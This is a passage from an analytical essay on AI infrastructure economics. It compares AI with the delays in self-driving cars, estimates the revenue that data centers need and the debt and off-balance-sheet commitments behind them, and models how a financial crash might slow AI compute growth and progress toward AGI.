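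Zoox has roughly 100 vehicles, compared with almost 4,000 at Waymo, according to La Nación's *Llegan a las calles autos sin asiento para el conductor*. It has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas. In November it began offering rides in Santa Monica, but only to employees and their friends and families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). In October it still couldn't charge for rides in San Francisco because it lacked state approval. The federal cap of 2,500 cars a year is about 25 times its current fleet, so for now the cap limits Zoox's growth less than its own pace of expansion does.

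### A delay for the technology, a loss for many investors

Self-driving technology arrived late. In late 2023, when Waymo was giving between 10,000 and 50,000 rides a week, the British transport writer Christian Wolmar concluded that driverless cars had "failed miserably", in a passage that Naked Capitalism quotes. Waymo now gives at least ten times as many rides, with far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause.

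The length of the delay depends on the forecast. Driverless taxis began serving the public across large American cities three to five years after the dates GM and Ford gave. Waymo forecast a million trips a day, 14 times its current volume. At 50% growth a year, it would reach that number in about 2033, around a decade late. Musk seemed to promise a private car that could drive itself anywhere, and nobody sells one yet.

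For the companies that gave up, the delay did as much harm as a failure would have. Waymo survived partly because Alphabet kept funding it for 17 years. *Robotaxi Service Expansion* (2026) reports that Amazon bought Zoox for $1.3 billion in June 2020, which gave Zoox a similarly patient owner. By the time GM stopped funding Cruise, it had already paid for most of the learning.

Some of the investment remained useful. Ford hired about 550 of Argo's staff into a new subsidiary, Latitude AI, to work on driver assistance, and Argo's founders started a company that makes self-driving trucks. Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit, began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025. GM moved Cruise's technology into the driver-assistance system it sells on ordinary cars. The boom's main legacy was engineers who knew what didn't work, and the surviving companies could hire them. It left little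 physical infrastructure, unlike the railway and telecoms booms.

### How far the comparison with general AI holds

Language models have a large advantage over self-driving cars because customers pay for them while they are still unreliable. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft or a piece of code can check it, discard it and ask again. A passenger can't undo a bad turn, so a robotaxi that still needs a safety driver earns no more than a taxi while costing more to build. By Todd's count, frontier AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, roughly 200 times the guess above for Waymo. Those sales fund much of their further development, whereas self-driving developers depended on investors and parent companies for a decade.

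Extra training compute also improves language models at many tasks at once, as the earlier experiments with families of open models showed for task length. Money spent on self-driving in 2017 paid for engineers, sensors, maps and test miles for one job in a few places, and the results didn't carry over as well to the next city. By McKinsey's count, investment in autonomous driving peaked that year and then dropped sharply, years before there was anything to sell. If AI companies keep earning more, they are less likely to lose their funding halfway.

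The comparison is stronger when AI agents work without supervision. METR measures its time horizon at a 50% success rate, which is too low for moving money, changing hospital records or running a company's servers. The table applies the earlier simple model, which assumes a constant risk of failure, to a hypothetical agent with a 40-hour horizon, about a working week.

| Reliability needed | Longest task |
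|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

Beyond the second row, each extra nine of reliability makes the tasks an agent can do that reliably about ten times shorter. The horizon has to grow tenfold to make up for this, which takes about 23 months if it doubles every seven. Karpathy's rule that every nine takes about the same amount of work then follows from the trend. At that rate, an agent that could do a given job 99% of the time would need more than five years to reach 99.998%, which matches a human driver's reliability on injury crashes. Faster doubling shortens this time in proportion, so additional spending on compute does help here. If the risk is highest at the start of a task, as Hamilton's reanalysis suggests, the reliable tasks are shorter still.

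Few jobs need to be done as reliably as driving, and people can often fix an AI agent's mistakes. Agents can also ask for help, as Waymo's cars do, but only when they recognize that they need it. One passenger told CBS News that his Waymo sped up in a construction zone while police were nearby. An agent that was confidently wrong like this would need constant supervision, so its owner would save much less on wages.

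Karpathy says the experience of self-driving reinforced his caution about AI timelines, and he described robotaxi deployments as minimal and uneconomical. Waymo's fleet and safety record have weakened the claim that deployments are minimal, but its empty miles and need for outside capital are consistent with the claim that they are uneconomical. His caution applies best to forecasts in which AI companies earn trillions of dollars by replacing workers across the economy, such as the revenue trend that Todd extrapolates to 2030, because customers, insurers and regulators would each have to trust AI agents, one industry at a time.

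The self-driving precedent applies least to AI research. An agent that runs experiments inside a lab can fail often, because a failed experiment usually wastes compute and some staff time, and researchers can run it again. A lab also doesn't need a regulator's permission to let its models write its code. The fastest forecasts rely on AI speeding up AI research, so slow adoption elsewhere, like that of driverless cars, would delay the progress they predict mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

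## Whether the spending is a bubble

Most companies that invested in self-driving cars lost money because paying passengers came years later than promised. The same could happen to AI data centers on a much larger scale. People use the word "bubble" for anything from high share prices to general silliness. A testable definition is that the spending is a bubble if the revenue investors can reasonably expect won't cover the cost of the assets, plus a normal return, before the assets wear out. By this definition, the spending could be a bubble even if the technology succeeds, and a fall in share prices wouldn't be enough to show that it is one.

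### What the data centers have to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh, who compared the build-out with the railroads, also estimated the revenue it needs. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports his October revision, in which companies invest nearly $9 trillion in the United States from 2025 through 2032 and add 188 gigawatts of capacity. Once mature, that capacity has to bring in $3.55 trillion a year to earn a 10% return. His September estimate was $3.725 trillion.

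An asset that costs C, lasts n years and has to earn a return of r must clear, after running costs,

yearly cash = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that computing equipment, about two-thirds of the cost, lasts six years, and that half of revenue is left after running costs. Assuming also that buildings and power infrastructure last 30 years, a simplified version of his calculation goes like this:

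- $6 trillion of computing equipment has to clear about $1.38 trillion a year.
- $3 trillion of buildings and power infrastructure has to clear about $0.32 trillion.
- Together they need $1.7 trillion of cash, or $3.4 trillion of revenue.

That is within 5% of his result, so the formula can also show the effect of other equipment lives.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed each year | Source |
|---|---|---|
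| None | $3.55 trillion | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| One-third of revenue left after running costs | $5.38 trillion | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Equipment lasts three years | $5.7 trillion | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Equipment lasts four years | About $4.4 trillion | Simplified formula |
| Equipment lasts eight years | About $2.9 trillion | Simplified formula |

The useful life of the chips matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. Slides from Columbia Business School put it at four to six years for AI chips, so six is at the favorable end. But if Nvidia is right that customers renewed rentals of its older Hopper chips at higher prices in 2026, six years could be an underestimate.

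CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together have annual revenue of around $100 billion, which would have to grow about 80% a year to reach the $3.55 trillion target by 2032. Their revenue has grown faster than that. If it kept tripling every year, it would get there in a little over three years. At 50% a year, it would take almost nine years.

Two labs' sales are an imperfect measure of the return on this spending, because many of the data centers will run search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, which already earn money. The investor Tunguz starts from about $150 billion in revenue today and a target of $1.35 trillion in five years, which would require growth of 55% a year. But only money from final customers repays the investment. When a lab rents chips from a cloud company, both record revenue, but the same customer's payment has to support them both.

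The research firm Gartner calculates that owners of AI data centers need a cumulative $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return (Ma, 2026, *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*). If AI revenue is $100 billion in 2026, it would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year to reach that total.

By Tunguz's figures, the whole enterprise software market is worth about $1.4 trillion today, so AI companies can't reach $3.55 trillion by replacing existing software. They would have to take a share of what employers now pay people, which is the market Aschenbrenner has in mind. The spending looks reasonable if AI agents can do a large part of white-collar work by the early 2030s, but probably not if they remain helpful tools that people have to supervise.

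### Cash, bonds and neocloud loans

The large technology companies used to pay for data centers out of their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the four hyperscalers and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than four times as much in 2025. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their operations bring in. The European Central Bank (ECB) came to a similar conclusion in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, turned negative this year at most hyperscalers, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. These companies are still profitable, but they now need outside funding to keep building at this rate.

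The companies have raised much of the money for this spending with bonds. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta borrowed about $214 billion in 2026 up to early December, compared with $83 billion in 2025, according to The Week. The Federal Reserve uses a wider measure that covers all debt for advanced computing. Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $680 billion of new debt by October in its November *Financial Stability Report*, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt is now outstanding, not counting private loans.

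Investors have begun to charge hyperscalers more to borrow. The ECB found that hyperscalers' bonds paid a growing premium over bonds from other companies with the same credit rating, especially at long maturities. The ECB suggests investors may consider the ratings too generous.

Neoclouds are in a weaker position because they have no search engine or online shop to fall back on. The listed ones have borrowed about $100 billion, nine times their annual revenue. Parekh, citing The New York Times, writes that CoreWeave had $72 billion of liabilities in October. CoreWeave commits to its buildings for at least 15 years, while its customers' contracts are shorter. If those customers leave or demand lower prices, it still owes the rent. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, hasn't completed any data centers. It needs $174 billion to deliver on $430 billion of contracts, mostly with OpenAI.

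The mismatch extends beyond the neoclouds. According to the ECB, the debt funding the build-out lasts longer than the economic life of much of the equipment it buys, especially chips. Borrowers therefore have to buy new chips while still paying for the old ones.

### Promises that stay off the balance sheet

Companies have also made commitments that don't appear as debt in their accounts. The Fed estimated these for Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The breakdown below combines figures from The Irish Times and Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026).

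| Obligations of the seven companies | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt on their balance sheets, expected by the end of 2026 | Over $800 billion |
| Leases they have signed that have not yet begun | About $1 trillion |
| Take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Over $2 trillion |

A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. A residual value guarantee obliges a company to make up the difference if an asset sells for less than an agreed amount. Suppose a neocloud borrows against $10 billion of chips, and a large company guarantees that they will still be worth $3 billion in four years. If the neocloud defaults and the chips sell for only $1 billion, the guarantor pays the lender $2 billion. The chips are most likely to lose their value when demand for AI falls, which would also hurt the guarantor's own business.

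The Fed's total of more than $3 trillion is the maximum the companies might have to pay, which is not comparable to $3 trillion of debt. Some guarantees will never cost anything, and the companies get computing capacity or electricity in return for their lease and contract payments. Fed Governor Michael Barr pointed out in a speech on November 16 that firms usually report these sums without discounting future payments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. If a company pays $3 trillion in equal installments over 15 years, the payments are worth about $1.9 trillion today at a 6% interest rate. The ECB's estimate for the end of June is higher, at more than $4 trillion, possibly because it covers other companies or contracts.

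Even after these adjustments, the commitments are probably larger than the companies' debt. According to the Fed, the commitments mean that the strongest companies could absorb losses that would otherwise hit lenders, but also that these companies' exposure to a downturn may be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets show.

Meta's Hyperion data center shows why a rich company would use such a structure. Key4biz's *AI, una corsa da 10 trilioni di dollari entro il 2032* reports that Meta had outside investors finance most of the $30 billion project and accepted an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than it would probably have paid by borrowing directly. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the higher rate could cost Meta more than $5 billion over the life of the deal. In return, Meta keeps roughly $27 billion of borrowing off its balance sheet.

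### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing shows what these commitments look like from the customer's side. Tom's Hardware added up the deals it names.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | No |
| Google and other suppliers of TPU chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Deliveries in 2028–2031 | Not stated |
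| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google, existing contract | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | No |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | No |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | No |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | Over $20 billion (expected) | First capacity in 2027 | No |

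"No" means that Anthropic can leave only if the supplier fails to meet its obligations. The total is between $782 billion and $807 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio with an annual compute bill of $103 billion, it would need about $214 billion in annual revenue, a little over three times its third-quarter rate of $68 billion. If revenue kept growing at its third-quarter pace of 47% a quarter, it would reach that level in about nine months. At 50% a year it would take almost three years, and Anthropic would probably lose a lot of money in the meantime. It could cut its costs by ending the SpaceXAI deal, which accounts for more than a third of the $103 billion.

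### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Many of these companies also own stakes in each other. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a smaller company, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Barr put the cumulative equity investments of hyperscalers and chipmakers in AI labs and cloud startups at over $100 billion (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*).

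Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the chipmaker's products. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost around $2.5 billion to make, so the chipmaker has paid that much for a $10 billion stake in the lab, and it reports $10 billion of sales. If the lab later finds enough paying customers, everyone gains. If it doesn't, the chipmaker has to write off its stake, and its earlier sales will have overstated demand.

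Google owns shares in Anthropic, supplies its chips and resells its models. It also provides credit support for $15.6 billion of construction loans to Nexus, a developer that is building data centers for Anthropic in Texas. Anthropic gets almost half of its revenue through Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, all of which also rent it computing capacity. The revenue is still real, because these companies resell the models to their own customers. But Anthropic's prospectus says that "a significant portion" of its customers are AI startups that depend on venture capital, and they would spend less if that funding dried up.

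The Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, found that more than half of the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies. Such circular equity is too small to explain most of the boom, since it equals only about seven weeks of the four hyperscalers' capital spending. It matters more to the labs and neoclouds, which, as Barr says, will eventually have to replace it with revenue from customers.

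### The credit scare of autumn 2026

Lenders started to doubt the weakest borrowers in the summer, and the doubts spread to share prices in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt passes 855 basis points (8.55% a year) |
| September | Companies issue $23 billion of AI debt worldwide, compared with $113 billion in June |
| Mid-October | CoreWeave's shares fall almost 25% in a week, and the yield on one of its bonds passes 15% |
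| November 13 | The Fed names AI as the most-cited risk in its survey |
| November 18 | The ECB compares the borrowing with the dot-com and mortgage booms |
| November 19 | Anthropic starts trading on the Nasdaq |
| Early December | Oracle and CoreWeave are 70% below their peaks and Nvidia 38% below, after a small rebound |

The July figure comes from IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*, which translates it into a roughly 50% chance that CoreWeave will default within five years. If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, as is usually assumed, an insurance price of 8.55% implies a default risk of about 13% a year. By October, bond prices implied a risk above 60%. Such figures overstate the risk investors expect, because sellers of insurance also want to be paid for taking it on.

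CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said markets can act irrationally and the company's contracts were more than enough to cover its debts. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which owns shares in CoreWeave, said its cost of capital was falling. CoreWeave's shares recovered somewhat after he spoke but had fallen again by December.

Some of the trouble had causes other than doubts about AI. The Iran war and higher oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest level in more than 20 years, and the Fed was raising interest rates, which made borrowing more expensive. A personal scandal that led Huang to step down temporarily in November also hurt Nvidia's shares. Dagens PS's *Festen slut enligt ECB* (2026) reports that the shares fell even after record results.

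The drop in debt issuance compares single months, so it may be less alarming than it looks. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt and that companies shelved some bond sales. But The Week puts AI-related borrowing in the United States at $850 billion by early December, $170 billion more than the Fed had counted by October. If the two figures measure the same thing, which isn't certain, lending had picked up again.

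The Fed's survey also needs some caution because it had only 23 respondents. Eighty-seven percent of them named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that they answered in September and October, and that many were thinking of cyberattacks as well as debt. Neither central bank predicted a crash. The ECB stopped short of calling AI a bubble, and Barr said he was less concerned about direct losses than about hedge funds that might have to sell assets quickly to repay their own loans.

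Anthropic's listing, in the middle of this scare, was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's in June (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Investors were evidently still willing to buy shares in a company they considered one of the strongest, while they charged CoreWeave crisis rates. This suggests they were separating strong companies from weak ones, which is some evidence against a general panic.

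European Central Bank (ECB) staff expect American stock market listings to raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. That would exceed the dot-com peak relative to GDP, and such waves have often coincided with peaks in share prices. The ECB also fears that large listings pass risks on to less informed buyers. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its shares for private investors.

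### The case against a bubble

Anthropic says customers want more computing capacity than it can supply, and Microsoft's finance chief says the same about its cloud. Telecom companies in 2000 had more capacity than customers wanted. Cloud revenue is growing 37% a year at Amazon, 43% at Microsoft's Azure and 82% at Google, by Tunguz's figures, and the share of American businesses using AI rose from 13% to 25% in the year to October. Labs spending investors' money account for some of the cloud growth, but not for the rise in adoption.

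Anthropic's accounts show that serving customers takes only about 15% of its revenue, which counters the old complaint that labs lose money on every customer. Its first-quarter and first-half results imply an operating profit of about $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but it returned to a loss in the third. The profit came while demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had ordered. The company warns that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

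Van Nieuwerburgh makes the same point about the whole industry, arguing that today's shortage supports high prices but doesn't show what prices will be once the data centers now under construction open. Prices for a given piece of work are already falling. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If prices fell by that much every year, customers would have to triple the amount of AI work they buy each year for revenue to grow 80% annually.

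Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, told CNBC that for three years investors have treated one sign of weakness after another as the end of the boom, and that shares went on to new highs each time. Those warnings were unreliable, but the next one could still be right. Greenhaus himself doesn't think companies can keep financing themselves indefinitely as interest rates rise.

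The evidence for a bubble is strongest among neoclouds and developers with large debts and only a few customers. It is much weaker for the hyperscalers, since they have other profits and can use spare capacity themselves. Nobody can yet say whether the build-out as a whole will be profitable, because most of the growth it requires would have to happen after 2026.

### What railways and telecoms suggest

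Two earlier booms were bubbles by the definition used here, although their technologies succeeded. Jay Cooke & Company, the bank financing the Northern Pacific railroad, failed in September 1873 and set off a financial panic, but American railroad mileage still more than doubled by 1890. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and two of the largest, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. The internet kept growing, and, as The Irish Times points out, cloud computing and online payments came only later.

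The Fed compares hyperscalers' spending and borrowing since 2020 with the telecom cycle that began in 1995. The AI boom hasn't overtaken the telecom cycle yet, but Barr thinks it may soon. The hyperscalers earn far more from their existing businesses than the telecom builders did, so they are much less likely to go bankrupt.

The assets compare less favorably. Some of the fiber stayed "dark", or unused, for years before demand caught up. Barr expects that spare substations and grid connections could wait in the same way, but doubts that old chips would be much use. Suppose demand arrives three years late and investors still want 10% a year. By the repayment formula, a building that lasts 30 years then has to earn about 1.4 times as much each year as planned. Chips that last six years have only three left, and have to earn 2.3 times as much while competing with newer chips.

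Lenders may not wait three years. Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers could struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029. Revenue that reached the required level in 2032 would come too late for borrowers who could not refinance.

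## What a crash would do to AI progress

If loans come due before the revenue arrives, some data-center owners will default and investors may stop paying for new sites. Forecasters disagree about how this would affect AI progress.

Some expect a crash to slow AI progress as labs lose funding, their compute grows more slowly and researchers leave. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* concludes that a crash would probably delay AGI, and notes that almost no published forecast allows for one. Others expect a compute overhang. Chips keep working when their owner goes bankrupt, so they would become cheap, and if researchers keep improving their methods, someone would eventually use the surplus to make up the lost ground quickly. Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares this to the World Wide Web, which spread so fast because its ingredients already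 existed.

### Less money, but still more chips

Spending adds to a stock of chips, so the stock can keep growing after spending falls. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and that buyers added 2.7 times as much that year as in 2024. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the sums from there are short:

- Buyers added about 13 million in 2025, since the stock had tripled from under 7 million.
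- If additions grow 2.7-fold again, buyers add 36 million in 2026 and the stock reaches 56 million.
- On the same trend they add 97 million in 2027, and the stock reaches 153 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier.
- If they halve their spending in 2027 instead, and a dollar buys 30% more compute, they add 36 × 0.5 × 1.3 = 23 million. The stock reaches 79 million, 1.4 times its size a year earlier.

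The result changes little if additions grow 2.2-fold in 2026 instead of 2.7-fold, as they would with 70% more spending and 30% better chips. If spending then halved in 2027, the stock would still grow about 1.4-fold.

The table shows some other cases. The third row assumes that the four hyperscalers account for about $575 billion of the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in 2026.

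| Spending in 2027 | Compute added (millions of H100-equivalents) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on trend | 97 | 2.7-fold |
| Same as in 2026 | 47 | 1.8-fold |
| Hyperscalers spend the same, everyone else halves | 37 | 1.7-fold |
| Everyone halves | 23 | 1.4-fold |
| Everyone cuts 90% | 5 | 1.1-fold |

Even in the last row, the stock of compute grows over the year. But all of these cuts would slow its growth sharply, and progress has depended on that growth. If spending stayed at half its 2026 level, the stock would reach 149 million at the end of 2029, slightly below the 153 million that the trend gives for the end of 2027.

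### How long the surplus would last

A surplus helps only if it is still usable when someone wants it. The surplus fiber from the telecom crash of the early 2000s stayed usable. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies past bubbles, told Transformer that companies had laid cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. Much of the cost went into digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades, and companies can cheaply pull new fiber through them.

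An analysis reported by Fortune (2026) puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years, though hyperscalers spread the cost over five or six in their accounts. In that analysis, a chip becomes obsolete when its revenue no longer covers running costs, the yearly share of its purchase price and a return for investors. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) uses a looser test, whether the chip's work sells for more than its electricity and cooling cost.

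Whether rent covers a chip's running costs matters more after a crash, because whoever buys a bankrupt company's chips at a discount no longer has to earn back the original price. With the same overhead multipliers as before, an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts. That costs 11 cents an hour if electricity is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is a guess. At the late November 2026 rental price of $2.95 an hour, the rent could fall 96% and still pay for the power. If staff, repairs and the building added another 30 cents an hour, also a guess, the rent could fall about 86% and still cover all of these costs.

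Physical wear seems slower than the three-year figure suggests. The blogger Sean Goedecke collected some evidence:

- The head of AWS said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020.
- Google has said that some of its eight-year-old TPUs are fully in use.
- One person running an academic cluster reported that fewer than 20% of the GPUs had failed in six years.

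The first two claims come from companies that gain if buyers believe chips last, and the third is an anonymous comment. Software can also extend a chip's life. Alpine Macro, a research firm cited by Fortune (2025), found that newer software makes an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that a larger number of old chips can often replace the latest ones for inference.

In December 2025, Princeton CITP argued that low rental prices showed weak demand for older chips. Within months the H100's rental price had recovered, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September 2026. This shows that old chips are useful when compute is scarce, but not that they would hold their value in a slump, when buyers could get newer ones cheaply.

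The next table continues the example in which spending halves in 2027 and stays there, with chips improving 30% a year.

| End of year | Stock if chips don't wear out (millions) | Stock if chips last three years (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 56 | 54 |
| 2027 | 79 | 73 |
| 2028 | 110 | 90 |
| 2029 | 149 | 93 |

A three-year chip life would make little difference at first, because nearly nine-tenths of the chips in use at the end of 2026 would be less than two years old. It would matter a lot in 2029, when the large 2026 purchases wear out and the stock almost stops growing. With six-year lives, the 2029 total would be only about 1% lower than if chips never wore out. An overhang could therefore last into the early 2030s if Goedecke's evidence is representative, but only until about 2029 if the three-year estimate is right.

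The buildings may not be easy to reuse either. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that data centers full of GPUs suit little besides AI, and that many of those built for training are far from users, where land and power are cheap. A reader replied under the article that distance adds little delay. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin answering. The reader is more convincing on this point, at least for chatbots and agents, so a remote training site could probably serve customers. But Greenstein's first objection still applies if demand for AI itself collapses.

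### A crash among weak borrowers, or among all of them

If the crash hits only neoclouds and weaker labs, it mostly changes who controls the chips. Transformer suggests that companies with enough money and conviction could buy compute for cents on the dollar, and perhaps speed up their own research. Lower prices can also make up for smaller budgets. If the rent for an H100 fell from $2.95 to 50 cents an hour, a research team that had lost two-thirds of its budget could still rent almost twice as many chip-hours as before.

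The leading labs would benefit less from a crash than newcomers, because they have already agreed to pay for compute years ahead. But a lab that has to pay for its chips anyway saves almost nothing by stopping a training run. If Anthropic lost half its paying customers, it could move the compute that served them to research, which would raise the compute for training, research and internal use by about 20%. It could do this for as long as its cash lasted.

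The company's money could last quite a long time. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its prospectus, which shows $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. The table estimates how long this $131.7 billion would last without new funding. It assumes that the five largest contracts cost their full average of $103 billion a year, that serving customers and selling to them take the same share of revenue as in the first half of 2026, and that wages and other costs stay at about $11 billion a year.

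| Annual revenue | SpaceXAI deal | Yearly loss | Cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (third-quarter rate) | Kept | $59 billion | 2.2 years |
| $68 billion | Ended | $22 billion | 6 years |
| $34 billion | Kept | $86 billion | 1.5 years |
| $34 billion | Ended | $49 billion | 2.7 years |

These are probably underestimates, since suppliers will deliver much of the capacity later and Anthropic raised more money when it listed its shares in November. They also leave out its smaller contracts. Anthropic's credit rating is BB+, one notch below investment grade, and Mowshowitz puts the yield on its junior debt at about 8.5%, compared with more than 15% on one of CoreWeave's bonds in October. Lenders evidently expect Anthropic to outlast the neoclouds. A lab that needs new investors every year would have to cut its research much sooner than Anthropic would.

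A crash could also reach the hyperscalers. David Bader, quoted in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), warns that if AGI doesn't arrive on the expected schedule, trouble could spread through several debt markets at once, from highly rated bonds to private loans. It could also spread through shareholdings, because Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia own stakes in AI labs and count increases in the value of those stakes as income. DSHR's Blog (2026) relays an estimate that this raised S&P 500 earnings by about 12% in the first quarter of 2026. If OpenAI raised money at a lower valuation, the same companies would have to report losses, and their shares would probably fall.

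Such losses take no cash out of the company, though, and the hyperscalers fund most of their capital spending without borrowing. The big four's borrowing in 2026 came to less than 30% of their planned capital spending. Even if all of it had gone into data centers and nobody lent to them, they could still pay for about 70% of their 2026 spending. Halving that spending would take a decision by their managers, perhaps under pressure from shareholders, and Alphabet's purchase commitments would make a quick cut difficult, so the halving in the example is a severe case.

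Researchers might leave a lab even if it kept its chips. If OpenAI's shares fell 70%, as CoreWeave's have from their peak, the average employee would lose about $1 million of the value of their 2025 share award. The lab would have to replace some of that loss with cash when it was short of cash. But rival labs' shares would fall too, so many people would have no better offer within AI. Transformer notes that after the dot-com crash, skilled developers looked for new jobs or joined startups at lower salaries than during the boom.

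Governments could also take over some of the surplus. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress turn stranded data centers into a public cloud and fund AI research that companies drop. That would keep the chips running, but probably on different research than the labs would have done.

### How long the delay might be

Few forecasters have put a number on the effect of a crash. Todd, in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (May 2024), expected a crash to lengthen AI timelines only modestly, mainly by making it harder for startups without revenue to raise money.

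A reader disagreed, arguing that a crash would break the exponential growth in investment and staff on which AI depends. The iPhone, for example, depended on such growth far less, the reader argued, since Apple held more than $250 billion in 2017 and had no good way to invest it. Todd replied that share prices could crash without investment falling much, since hyperscalers' revenues depend little on the business cycle. He conceded that this had seemed more plausible when he wrote the article, because hyperscalers then spent much less relative to their revenue and funded less of the investment with debt. He also argued that past investment had already secured much of the growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. This last point persuaded the reader, who no longer thought that falling investment and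 weaker models were likely to reinforce each other.

For labs with long contracts, Todd's point about timing is stronger than it was in 2024, because some of Anthropic's capacity will arrive as late as 2031. It is weaker for labs that rely on neoclouds, which may go bankrupt before they finish building.

Another forum discussion, *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, considers a milder case in which models stop improving much. One participant thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could each reach about $100 billion of revenue from wider adoption alone. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, each could afford about 5 gigawatts. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI had each lab reaching 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. On those figures, the two labs could keep roughly that much compute but couldn't go on multiplying it. The same participant expects a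 slowdown to do more damage if it comes after another round of large gains, because the industry will have borrowed more by then.

The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, which ties the growth of an agent's time horizon to the growth of compute, can give a rough delay in years. They didn't apply it to a crash, but they published a web calculator that accepts any path of spending. In the halving example, the world's compute grows 2.7-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029. A lab that quadruples its compute every year achieves the same growth in eight and a half months.

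| Case | Delay by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Labs keep their share of the world's chips | 2 years 3 months |
| The same, but chips last only three years | 2 years 7 months |
| Labs double their share by taking over cheap chips | 1 year 9 months |

In the first case, the delay would still be about two years and one month if labs would have slowed to threefold growth anyway. Cheap chips would recover about six months of that, because one doubling takes half a year at fourfold annual growth. On this rule, the overhang would offset only part of the slowdown.

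The rule may understate the overhang because it ties better methods to compute for experiments, which rules out a sudden breakthrough like the one Ord describes. It also leaves out the staff who would leave, and it treats a crash as unrelated to progress. If disappointment over stalled models caused the crash, much of the delay would have happened anyway. A crash caused by rising interest rates would show the effect of funding on progress more clearly.

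Most published dates for AGI should be read with the risk of a crash in mind. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, says its 2026 forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who accepts those dates but sees a 30% chance of a crash that delays AGI by 27 months should add about eight months to the average date. A longer slump would add more. *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes a warning that, once growth in compute and spending slows, it could take "quite a long time to get to AGI".

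### Earlier downturns and the pauses of 2026

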